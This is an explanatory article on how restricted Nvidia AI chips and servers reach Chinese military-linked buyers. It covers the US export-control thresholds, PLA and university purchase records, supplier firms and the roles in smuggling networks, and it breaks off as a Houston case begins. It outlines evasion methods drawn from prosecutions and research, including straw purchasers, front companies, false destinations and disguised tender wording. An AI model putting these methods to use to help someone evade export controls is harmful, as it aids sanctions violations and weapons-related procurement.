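# Covert procurement agents buying restricted AI hardware for defence-linked foreign buyers

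## What hardware is restricted, and why would a military buyer need an agent?

Covert procurement of AI hardware is the purchase of advanced computer chips, and the machines that contain them, for a buyer who cannot lawfully get them. Someone else places the order and hides who it is for. The trade grew after October 2022, when the United States began to require a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. American law matters so much because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and US export rules still apply to them after they leave the country.

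Governments worry most about defence-linked buyers: military units, arms makers, military research universities and companies that a government has tied to a foreign military. A procurement agent is a person or firm that buys on another's behalf, whether or not the agent knows who the final user is. The true buyer is the party who will use the hardware, whoever's name is on the order. Most of the public record concerns Nvidia hardware going to China, and in most of those cases nobody has proved that a military was the true buyer. Prosecutors often didn't need to prove it because of how the licence rules work.

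### Chips, baseboards and servers

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nearly all of these are multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands at once while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's accelerators developed from the graphics processing units (GPUs) it first made for computer games, and the industry still calls them GPUs. The Nvidia chips that appear repeatedly in court papers are, from oldest to newest, the A100, H100, H200 and B200.

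Large buyers seldom want loose chips (GPUs). Nvidia mounts eight of them on a baseboard, a circuit board with fast links that let the chips work on one problem together. A server maker such as Super Micro then adds ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network connections to make a server that a data centre can install in a rack. Smugglers may deal in any of these, and *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) alleges that one network moved GPUs, baseboards and whole servers. Tyler Fox, a special agent of the US Commerce Department, swore the affidavit in that case against Benlin Yuan, the president of an information technology company in Virginia.

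Substitutes are hard to find. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and the special memory they need is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The same server can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks out warships in satellite images, so export law treats it as dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military applications. When the Commerce Department announced its controls in October 2022, it said it feared China would use the chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and logistics, and improve autonomous military systems, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The rule's purpose clause, quoted by Fox, also mentions nuclear weapons development, intelligence analysis and surveillance. By November 2026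 the department had added cyber-espionage and disinformation. These are the government's reasons for its policy, and they don't show what any one shipment was for, since a Chinese internet company has ordinary commercial reasons to want the same servers.

### How the licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, keeps a list of sensitive goods, each with a control number. An exporter finds the number for its goods, looks up whether that number needs a licence for the destination country, and then checks the parties and the intended use against a separate set of rules. If either check shows that a licence is needed, the exporter must apply to the bureau and wait for its answer. The exporter must also file an electronic declaration for any shipment that needs a licence or is worth $2,500 or more. Fox notes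 that knowingly falsifying this declaration is itself a crime.

Of the three control numbers that matter for AI hardware, 3A090 covers the chips and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, including baseboards. The third, 5A002.z, covers equipment that falls under the older encryption controls, as many servers do, and also contains chips as powerful as those in 3A090. Fox puts one version of the A100 under 3A090.a; the H100, the H200 and several baseboards under 4A090.a; and Super Micro servers with A100 baseboards under 5A002.z. A shipment to China needs a licence under any of the three.

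The rule of 7 October 2022 caught a chip only if it combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as the originals and had slower links. The bureau closed that gap in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. It dropped link speed and adopted a measure called performance density, a change that Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes along with the extension of the licence requirement to 43 countries, which the bureau made to stop goods reaching China by way of third countries. (Fox's affidavit places the density test in the 2022 rule, but it came a year later.)

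Since then 3A090.a has covered any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or of at least 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more.

### The calculation for the A100 and H100

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, weighted by the precision of the numbers. The regulations define it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

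MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chipmakers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its 8-bit rating of 624 trillion gives the same TPP (624 × 8). The chip measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.04. The A100 therefore exceeds the thresholds on both tests, though it is only 4 per cent above the TPP threshold of 4,800.

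Nvidia's brochures list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the fastest H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The regulations use the rate without skipping, which is 989.4 trillion.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 |
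| H200 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its score is identical.

The density test makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid the TPP limit by splitting a design into smaller chips. If a manufacturer cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy three times as many. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a licence.

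### A place, a party or a use

The rules that follow from these numbers are of two sorts, and the difference decides what an investigator has to prove.

A destination control depends on where the buyer is, regardless of what it makes or whom it works for. For hardware over the thresholds, every buyer in China needs a licence, and Hong Kong counts as China for this purpose.

End-user and end-use controls restrict exports to particular parties or for particular purposes, and can apply anywhere in the world. The best known is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence, which is usually refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a party belongs on the list. The military end-user rule, set out in the bureau's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*,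 requires a licence to export goods from a set list if the exporter knows that they are, even in part, for a military use in China or for a Chinese military user "wherever located". The bureau names some of these users on a Military End-User List. The rule mostly covers goods less sensitive than an H100, so it matters chiefly for hardware that a civilian Chinese buyer could get without a licence.

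Another control depends on where a company is headquartered. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence for these chips even when the company is in, say, Singapore. The bureau restated this in guidance that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* summarises. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bureau went further and asserted that the requirement had always covered exports made on behalf of such a company, for example where the company was the purchaser "directly or indirectly". On that reading, an agent who buys for a Chinese firm needs a licence from the start, even if the servers never enter China.

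Prosecutors can prove a breach of the destination control without identifying the user. They must show that the goods went to China, or that the defendants agreed to send them there, without a licence and knowing that this was unlawful. The charge against Yuan, conspiracy to export GPUs and baseboards to China without a licence, is of this kind. A case under the military end-user rule would require proof of who the user was and what the exporter knew about them, and that evidence is usually in China. A prosecutor who can win on the destination alone has little reason to attempt the harder case. The absence of a military user from a charge sheet is therefore only weak evidence that none was involved, though it does not suggest that one was.

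### The rules in December 2026

In 2026 the US government loosened the rule for China in one place and tightened it in several others.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse any application for such a chip. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, at 15,830 and 4,800, but the newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

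An exporter must still get a licence. The applicant must show that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and that the total sent to China is no more than half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from the shipment, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures to stop outsiders from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user and that no party on the Entity List is involved in the deal. The rules therefore still exclude defence-linked buyers. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip that reaches China from a third country still faces a presumption of refusal.

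Even this lawful channel has narrowed. According to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), US officials had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to favour domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, without explaining why. The January rule remains in force.

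The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Advanced chips and servers now need a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user or country that the licence rules do not allow. The requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Shipments already on their way on 19 November have 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Exports of this hardware to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for deals among approved parties and a presumption of approval for the rest.

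The same rule also covers renting. Until November, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent time on H100s in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised for years that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. An exporter now needs a licence to ship the hardware to any country if it knows that the hardware is for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

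The remote-access controls have a weaker legal basis than the older controls. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had pressed Congress for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to act without one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about past data-centre deals contestable. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

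### Why a refused buyer turns to an agent

A Chinese weapons institute that wants a hundred H100 servers cannot order them in its own name. The seller would find it on the Entity List or recognise it as military, and applying for a licence would only draw the government's attention. Using the name of a civilian Chinese firm would not help much, because the destination control covers that firm too. The institute needs an agent whose order raises no licence question because the agent appears to be buying for use in a country where the hardware may lawfully go.

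Fox alleges this kind of substitution. According to the affidavit, the network obtained Nvidia GPUs through intermediaries who falsely claimed that the goods were for American customers, or for customers in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where exports did not then need a licence. A straw purchaser orders in its own name for someone who could not lawfully buy. Some straw purchasers are front companies, whose stated business hides their real purpose. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Tampa case in which prosecutors allege that the named buyer of GPUs bound for China was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case from the same summary, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left. Since November 2026, a shipment declared for either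 country has needed a licence unless the recipient is American-owned.

Agents differ in what they know, and the law treats them differently as a result.

An agent who knowingly buys for a listed military institute violates both the destination control and the end-user controls. EconoTimes identifies no military user in its account of the five prosecutions, which cover 14 defendants.

A country-only agent knows that the hardware is going to China but does not know, or cannot be shown to know, who will use it there. Yuan may be one, if Fox's allegations are right. Yuan allegedly agreed to make sure that inspectors examining a detained shipment did not mention China. Fox names a Hong Kong logistics company as the ultimate customer for some of the GPUs. A logistics company has little use for AI accelerators of its own, so it was probably buying for someone else, though Fox's summary of the case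 names no other buyer.

A deceived agent believes the cover story. Clear examples are rare in criminal files because prosecutors do not charge people they think were fooled. The closest example in Fox's account is an American warehouse company, though it did not buy anything. The orders it received from a Chinese logistics firm typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions.

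Criminal liability requires wilfulness, meaning the agent knew the conduct was unlawful, and a deceived agent lacks that knowledge. An agent who deliberately avoided asking is in a worse position, because the export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and a court can infer that awareness from the avoidance. An agent who knew only the destination country is as exposed to liability for breaching the destination control as one who was fully informed.

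An agent who knows only the destination country may nonetheless suit a military buyer best, because they can arrange payment, storage and shipping without learning which institute will receive the hardware. Investigators can arrest the agent, seize their phone, win a guilty plea and trace the route as far as Hong Kong or Shenzhen, and still have no evidence of who used the servers.

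## What do purchase records show about defence-linked buyers?

Many defence-linked buyers in China publish what they want to buy. Public bodies, including universities and units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, post purchase notices online, and researchers abroad collect them. The buyers have had little reason to be discreet. According to Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite ban* (2024), buying or selling the high-end chips that the United States restricts is not illegal in China. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, concluded that the PLA published requests to attract bids from companies with no history of military work. An agent in Virginia or Singapore may therefore be hiding a buyer that is advertising for the same chips under its own name.

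A purchase can leave several documents. In a tender, or request for proposals, the buyer describes the goods and invites bids. In an award notice, it names the winning supplier and usually the price. Some buyers also record delivery, and Reuters found dozens of Chinese entities that had bought and received Nvidia chips since the restrictions began. Researchers search these documents for the names of restricted chips and for servers that would contain them. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched more than 100,000 documents in 2024 for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

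### What the PLA asks for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

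PLA units wanted software to find American ships and submarines, to predict unrest from news and social media, and to make and detect deepfakes. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over a distance of more than 200 miles. Because most budgets were small and most deadlines were three to six months away, Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA was experimenting. They largely left out requests for semiconductors and did not count requests by type. Their study is therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants AI for, but provides little evidence of how many chips it buys.

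In April 2026, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which reports hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. The laboratory planned to use language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

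Sixteen chips is a small order by industry standards but enough for that job. The larger of the two models has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model, and sixteen can run eight copies or adapt the model to new data.

### WireScreen's 3,800 records

The widest survey of military chip requests comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In more than 540 of them, the buyer named a particular accelerator model, most often the A100.

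| Chip | Records naming it | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | November 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | November 2023 |

The A100 went on sale in May 2020, more than two years before the restriction, and WireScreen's announcement does not divide the 177 records by year, so some may describe purchases that needed no licence at the time. WireScreen places the 70 A800 records within the year or so when Nvidia could lawfully sell that chip to Chinese customers, although a seller who knew the customer was a military unit may still have needed a licence. The 540 records also cannot be counted as 540 purchases, because a buyer who finds no supplier and advertises again leaves two records for one need.

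Individual cases are more informative because they have dates and sometimes a stated use. In January 2024, more than a year after the A100 was restricted, a Beijing unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought four A100 servers that had to run hashcat, a program that uses GPUs to guess passwords at high speed. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer of American AI technology among the service branches in WireScreen's records.

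Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from the American companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen considers this consistent with a range for practising attacks. That is an inference from the list of purchases, and a unit learning to defend such equipment might have bought the same things.

The largest contract in the study is worth 395.99 million yuan, about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university that has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it to Digital China, a publicly listed distributor, for a cluster of 474 nodes (linked servers). That is about 835,000 yuan a node, slightly less than another Chinese university paid for two H200 chips in October 2026. Prices change, but the comparison suggests that most of the 474 servers did not have eight top-end accelerators each.

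The records also contain evidence that the restrictions made buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019, failed to complete some purchases after the 2022 and 2023 controls and had to advertise them again in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements.

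### Universities with military ties

Seven Chinese universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, specialise in research for the armed forces and the arms industry, and all are on the Entity List. According to figures compiled by the news magazine The Wire China, Chinese defence contractors in 2019 hired about a quarter of the employed graduates of three of them: Northwestern Polytechnical University, Beihang University and Harbin Engineering University. At a fourth, Harbin Institute of Technology, the share was 13 per cent.

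Baptista, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, found that over the previous year four Chinese universities had bought servers that contained restricted chips and were made by the American company Super Micro. Two of the four were among the Seven Sons. Harbin Institute of Technology, which has worked on missiles and satellites, recorded in a July notice that it had bought a system with eight A100s. Beihang, which does aerospace and defence research, announced on 16 March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four A100s. Two more universities, one with military links, had tried to buy similar machines. Baptista could not establish whether they succeeded or how the first four had obtained theirs.

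The newer H200 has since appeared in similar notices. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reported that Northwestern Polytechnical's management school bought two for 874,700 yuan, according to a notice of 21 October 2026. The university, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing capacity that included H200s. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported that the university's cybersecurity school had recorded buying two more for 796,000 yuan in a notice of 4 September. In the same week, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that another institution on the Entity List was still obtaining Nvidia hardware.

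According to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 fact sheet from C4ADS, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. They paid 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), an average of about $30,000 a chip.

The fact sheet gives varied examples. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely but had not yet awarded a contract. Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment, and Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server.

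The military links in these examples are looser than Beihang's. C4ADS calls Peking University's ties to the defence industry indirect, and it links Shanghai Maritime University to the military because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state shipbuilder. The evidence falls well short of showing that the 56 chips were military purchases.

Most university buyers seem to want modest numbers of chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified at least seven defence-supporting universities seeking access to H200s in 2026. Records going back to 2011 also showed more than 25 universities and laboratories with military ties using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found no sign that the universities wanted large quantities, and no evidence of export violations.

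### The suppliers

A Chinese university or military unit usually buys from a Chinese company. WireScreen mapped 374 firms connected to the purchases it studied. They range from long-established businesses, such as Digital China and Paratera, a listed company that rents out computing power, to firms with a single employee that exist only to bid for one Entity List buyer's contracts.

WireScreen describes small firms that increased their capital as much as 64-fold, switched from food trading to GPU distribution on the day they changed their names, or changed owners in step with a buyer's purchasing cycle. These details suggest that someone set the firms up for particular contracts, but do not show who. The firms did not have to conceal anything from the buyer.

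Having many small suppliers is not suspicious in itself. The 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024 examined in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* went to 1,560 different winners, an average of fewer than two each, in a programme that deliberately recruits civilian companies.

Some suppliers have had close ties to Nvidia. Sitonholy, a Tianjin company, was an Nvidia "elite partner" when it won a 780,000-yuan contract in 2022 to supply a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong with accelerators for high-speed data processing, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Nvidia says it has not done business with the company for several years.

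In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's online directory of Chinese partners with WireScreen's procurement database. Of more than 120 partners, at least 23 had won bids since 2022 from buyers that were on the Entity List or had military affiliations. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors and a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000.

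The partners vary as much as WireScreen's suppliers do. Amax Information Technologies in Suzhou, a subsidiary of a company listed in Taiwan, won more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four of the Seven Sons. Shanghai Pusai Electronics had 13 employees when it won a 90,000-yuan order in 2024 to supply a workstation to a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Another partner, Changkuai, shares a website registration number with Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. Three inventors appear on both Changkuai's patents and those of Sugon, Hygon's top shareholder. The United States has accused Sugon of building supercomputers for the PLA.

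These findings show that the partner did business with the military buyer, but not that it sold the buyer Nvidia chips, because many of the contracts do not specify what was inside the machines. Shandong Yiran, a partner that supplied the PLA's Naval Aviation University in 2020, told The Wire China that none of its military contracts had included Nvidia products and that its agreements forbid selling them to blacklisted customers.

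An award notice also identifies only the last seller. Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology sold Northwestern Polytechnical its two H200s in October, but someone else may have brought them into China, and Reuters could not find contact details for the firm. A later study, WireScreen (2026), found 54 purchases of advanced hardware by Tsinghua University in Beijing over seven months, but it also reached no conclusion about how the suppliers had obtained the equipment.

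In its September 2026 report *Covert Compute*, C4ADS searched trade data for the missing part of the chain. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS presents these as separate routes from the university purchases, and its summary does not link any of the shipments to a particular university or military unit.

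### How buyers describe the hardware

Early purchase notices often named the chip model, and some still do. But since the controls took effect, researchers have found many descriptions that make the American chip harder to identify.

Some buyers include the chips in larger orders, where a search by contract title would miss them. In late 2022 a Cyberspace Force signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a telecoms design institute a 2.56-million-yuan construction contract whose required deliveries included four Nvidia workstations. C4ADS also found restricted GPUs in large university orders for many products.

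Military units have also asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves. This makes the purchase look like domestic equipment. Units may do this more because Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy domestic technology than to hide the purchase from American investigators.

A similar explanation may apply to tenders that label the chip itself as domestic. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* describes research by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. In late 2025, several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Those are the figures for Nvidia's H200, and no Chinese chip in production had them. China National Nuclear Corporation,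 a state company with defence business, reportedly named the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but specified higher performance than the H20 offers. An official could create the same mismatch by accident when copying figures from a data sheet, but the repetition across institutions makes that less likely.

Other buyers rent computing power instead of buying chips. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 computing power. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles the PLA's supplies, awarded Paratera a framework contract worth 20 million yuan for GPU time. The military sends its work to hardware that stays in a commercial data centre, so customs officers have no military shipment to find.

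Researchers have published examples of each practice but no yearly totals, so it is hard to judge how much the wording has changed overall. Some buyers still name the chips they want. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s by name in May 2025, and Jilin University named the H200 in December 2025.

### What a tender can prove

A tender is strong evidence of demand because the buyer wrote it and had no reason to pretend. An award notice shows that a supplier also agreed to deliver, but a supplier who cannot find the chips may not do so. Many purchases fail, as the Jiangnan Institute's repeated advertisements illustrate.

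Researchers have sometimes claimed more than purchase records can show. WireScreen's announcement states that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The newspaper noted that the records do not document final delivery, as did The Wire China. Costello is probably right that some of the chips arrived, given the number of awards over many years, but award notices alone can't prove it irrefutably.

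The evidence is better for some buyers. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical reported purchases they had already made, which is stronger evidence than a request, and several Entity List institutions state on their own websites that they use older Nvidia chips. Scientific papers can be stronger still. Reuters' *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025), a review of more than 100 tenders and papers, cites a study in which researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities, all civilian institutions, wrote that they had trained a model on four H200s. For the PLA itself, the review cites a tender in which the Air Force Medical University in Xi'an sought eight H200s in August 2025 for medical AI and biosurveillance research.

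CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* points out that the A100 was available from 2020, so the servers at Beihang and Harbin may have been shipped to China legally. Their sale to the universities could still have broken American law, because both universities were on the Entity List before the A100 controls began, and American rules cover resale inside China as well as the original export. For example, a distributor could have imported a server legally in 2021 and broken American law by selling it to Beihang in 2026. Chinese law would not have stopped the sale.

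Any H200s that the Air Force Medical University received in 2025, before the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy, were almost certainly smuggled or diverted. It is harder to tell how Northwestern Polytechnical got its chips, because some licensed H200s had reached China by October 2026 and a licensed buyer could have resold them to the university. Resale to an Entity List buyer would still have been a violation, but no one would have had to smuggle the chips into China.

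Companies in China can legally sell some Nvidia products to universities on the Entity List if the products were made outside the United States, fall below the technical thresholds and contain few enough controlled parts. CSET analysts estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China. A contract between an Nvidia partner and a listed university is therefore weak evidence of an illegal sale unless the chip is known.

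Most of the records that The Wire China reviewed did not show how the buyer would use the equipment. Northwestern Polytechnical bought two of its H200s for a management school, but in another request it wanted servers that could process data collected by drones. A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States told the magazine that military contracts were a small part of Beihang's work and compared it to American universities that do classified research. The hashcat request and the laboratory's modelling project are unusual because a military buyer stated a task.

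Published records also omit an unknown number of purchases. Probasco and colleagues saw no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems, which suggests that the PLA buys its most sensitive equipment in other ways. Some notices conceal the buyer's name, which usually indicates a sensitive state body. C4ADS counted only chips that buyers named explicitly and believes its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Counting failed tenders and lawful sales inflates the totals, and nobody knows whether this outweighs the omissions.

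### Replies from the companies and from China

Nvidia responds mainly that the quantities are small. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the PLA's requests were for far fewer. The company has called it "silly" to suggest that the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and says that China has millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, also argues that the PLA would not trust American technology.

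Many PLA tenders require domestic technology, and the military has awarded contracts to companies whose selling point was Huawei's AI chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot judge from public documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The comparison with 100,000-chip systems is less persuasive, because none of the military requests with a stated purpose needed a system of that size. Nvidia's "a few dozen" also looks low as an estimate of demand. Three requests out of hundreds, for sixteen H100s, the medical university's eight H200s and the four password-cracking servers, come to 56 accelerators if each server held the usual eight chips. Nvidia's figure could be right only if most of the requests went unfilled.

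Nvidia told The Wire China that any company may join its partner network and that membership does not mean receiving products from Nvidia. It did not answer questions about how it vets partners. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew of the PLA's purchases. When Baptista asked about the university servers, Nvidia said that it works closely with customers and the US government on compliance, and Super Micro declined to comment on the documents.

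Chinese officials have neither confirmed nor denied the purchases. The commerce ministry did not respond to Baptista. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the embassy in Washington, told The Wire China that the United States used national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly, and that China supports lawful business cooperation.

The documents are becoming harder to find. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and both notices had disappeared from public view by the time AFP reported on Northwestern Polytechnical's H200s in November 2026.

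## How is a covert purchasing network organised?

Chinese purchase notices identify the buyer and the last seller. American prosecutors usually start with whoever bought the hardware in the United States, and their court filings are the best public account of the people in between. The filings cover only the networks that investigators caught, and many of the details in them remain allegations.

### The usual roles

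The true buyer ultimately pays for the hardware. A coordinating broker takes the buyer's request, finds the goods and directs everyone else. A financier provides the money, usually before the goods move. A straw purchaser or front company places the order with the supplier. Warehouse and inspection staff receive the hardware, check that it is genuine and sometimes repack it. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for other firms, books the shipment and often files the export declaration. A receiving firm abroad takes delivery and passes the goods on.

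One person or firm often does several of these jobs. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors described the contractor Ting-Wei Sun as a broker and "fixer" who arranged orders and also helped set up dummy servers to show an inspector, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors say Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If so, firms that moved the servers also supplied the money for them.

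The people in these roles know different things. The broker usually knows most, because nobody else deals with both the customer and the suppliers. The true buyer knows what the hardware is for, but an institute that buys from a Chinese dealer may never learn which American placed the original order. A straw purchaser knows the supplier, the price, the source of the payments, and that the end user named in the paperwork is false. Warehouse staff can see what is in the boxes but may not know who owns them. A freight forwarder may know only the description and destination on the papers, both of which can be false.

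Some of this division is purely practical. An American supplier is more willing to sell to an American company, somebody has to be there to open the boxes, and exporters of ordinary goods use forwarders too. Dividing the work also limits what investigators can learn from any one arrest. But each extra participant is another possible witness, and the Houston case shows how badly participants can misjudge events when none of them has the whole picture.

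### The Houston network

Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston investigation that led to the charge against Benlin Yuan, produced the most detailed public record. Fox's affidavit against Yuan does not name the companies. Christopher O'Neill, another Commerce Department agent, swore a second affidavit, against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn. The Wire China identified most of the firms in March 2026 from court filings and company records.

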